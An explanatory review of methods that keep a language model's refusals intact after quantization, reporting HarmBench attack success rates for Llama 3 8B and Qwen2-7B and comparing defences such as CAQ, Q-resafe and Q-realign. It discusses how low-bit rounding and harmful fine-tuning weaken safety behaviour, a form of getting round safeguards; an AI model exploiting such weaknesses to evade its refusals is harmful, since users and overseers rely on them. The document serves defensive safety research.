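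At each step, the method picks a random direction v, moves all the weights θ slightly along it and then the opposite way, and measures the loss f both times. The estimated gradient is

g = [ f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv) ] / (2β) × v,

where β sets the size of the move. If the losses are 0.503 and 0.499 and β is 0.001, the factor in front of v is 2, so the method moves the weights against v. Averaged over many directions, such steps lower the mean loss in a small neighbourhood around the weights. This favours flat regions, where small errors do little harm.

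According to a theorem in the paper, one such step makes the loss less sensitive to random errors if the step is small enough and ordinary training has already reached a point with zero gradient. A hundred training steps are unlikely to reach such a point exactly, so the experiments matter more. The table gives HarmBench attack success rates for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Training | Unquantized | W4A16 | W4A4 |
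|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.7% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| 100 ordinary steps | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% |
| Then 10 zeroth-order steps, selected layers | 7.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% |
| Then 10 zeroth-order steps, all layers | 6.7% | 6.7% | 14.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training. The rates appear to be based on 300 requests, so the extra gain of 2.3 points at W4A4 amounts to about seven answers. With a second classifier, Llama Guard 3, the drop at W4A4 was larger, from 25.0% to 17.7%.

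In the all-layer version, the HarmBench rate under strong weight noise was 12.0% both before and after the extra steps. If those steps had found a much flatter region, the model should also have become more robust to this noise. Some of the gain under quantization may therefore come from small weight changes that happened to round differently.

The selected layers were those where noise or rounding raised the loss on safety data most. The paper also tested selection by SNIP, which chose four neighbouring layers in the middle of the network. With those layers, the attack success rate at W4A16 was 11.3%, worse than the 9.0% without zeroth-order steps. This supports the argument that pruning scores misjudge sensitivity to rounding, though the comparison is between whole layers, not individual weights.

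Results for Qwen2-7B at W4A4 are weak evidence about safety because the quantized model had collapsed, with a perplexity above 3,000. Before any extra training, its attack success rate was 0% when scored by the HarmBench classifier, 72.3% by Llama Guard and 100% by phrase matching.

### Comparing the methods

The table compares CAQ, which targets output tokens, with the alternatives. "Harmful requests" means that researchers tested how the protected model answered them.

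| Method | Needs the base model | Safety data | Precision tested | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAQ | Yes | None | W4A4 | One model |
| Q-resafe | No | Prompts, which can be harmless | 2 to 8 bits | Yes |
| Critical Weight Protection | No | 128 harmful requests | 4 bits, with 20 to 60% of weights at 16 | Yes |
| Cache protection with PCR | No | At least 50 prompts that the model refuses | Low-bit cache, 16-bit weights | Yes |
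| Q-realign | No | About 650 harmful requests | W8A8 and W4A16, but poor at W4A4 | Yes, after harmful fine-tuning |
| BitDelta | Yes, to isolate alignment training | None | 1-bit delta, full-precision starting weights | Yes, but with a harmful delta |
| Zeroth-order training | No | 800 safety examples | W4A16 and W4A4 | Yes |

CAQ's advantage is that it works at W4A4 without safety data. Several alternatives have better evidence on refusals because their researchers tested more than one model on harmful requests. Q-realign greatly reduced harmful answers, but it starts from a model whose refusals fine-tuning has already weakened. PACT is meant to prevent that damage during training, and Tan and colleagues don't compare the two.

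The table's only direct comparison between methods is Al Hakim and colleagues' test of their score against SNIP, and both select weights. No one seems to have tested token-level protection directly against weight-level protection. Scores from different papers can't replace such a test, because they can differ widely even for the same model. For the unquantized Llama 3.1 8B, Wee and colleagues measured 62.6% on SafetyBench, while Al Hakim and colleagues measured 76.5%. That gap is more than five times CAQ's gain over OSTQuant.

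A fair comparison would use the same model, prompts and memory budget for every method, and count refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Without an equal memory budget, a method that keeps 60% of weights at 16 bits may do well simply because it rounds fewer of them. Some methods could also be combined, since zeroth-order training comes before quantization, CAQ acts during it and Q-resafe repairs the model afterward.
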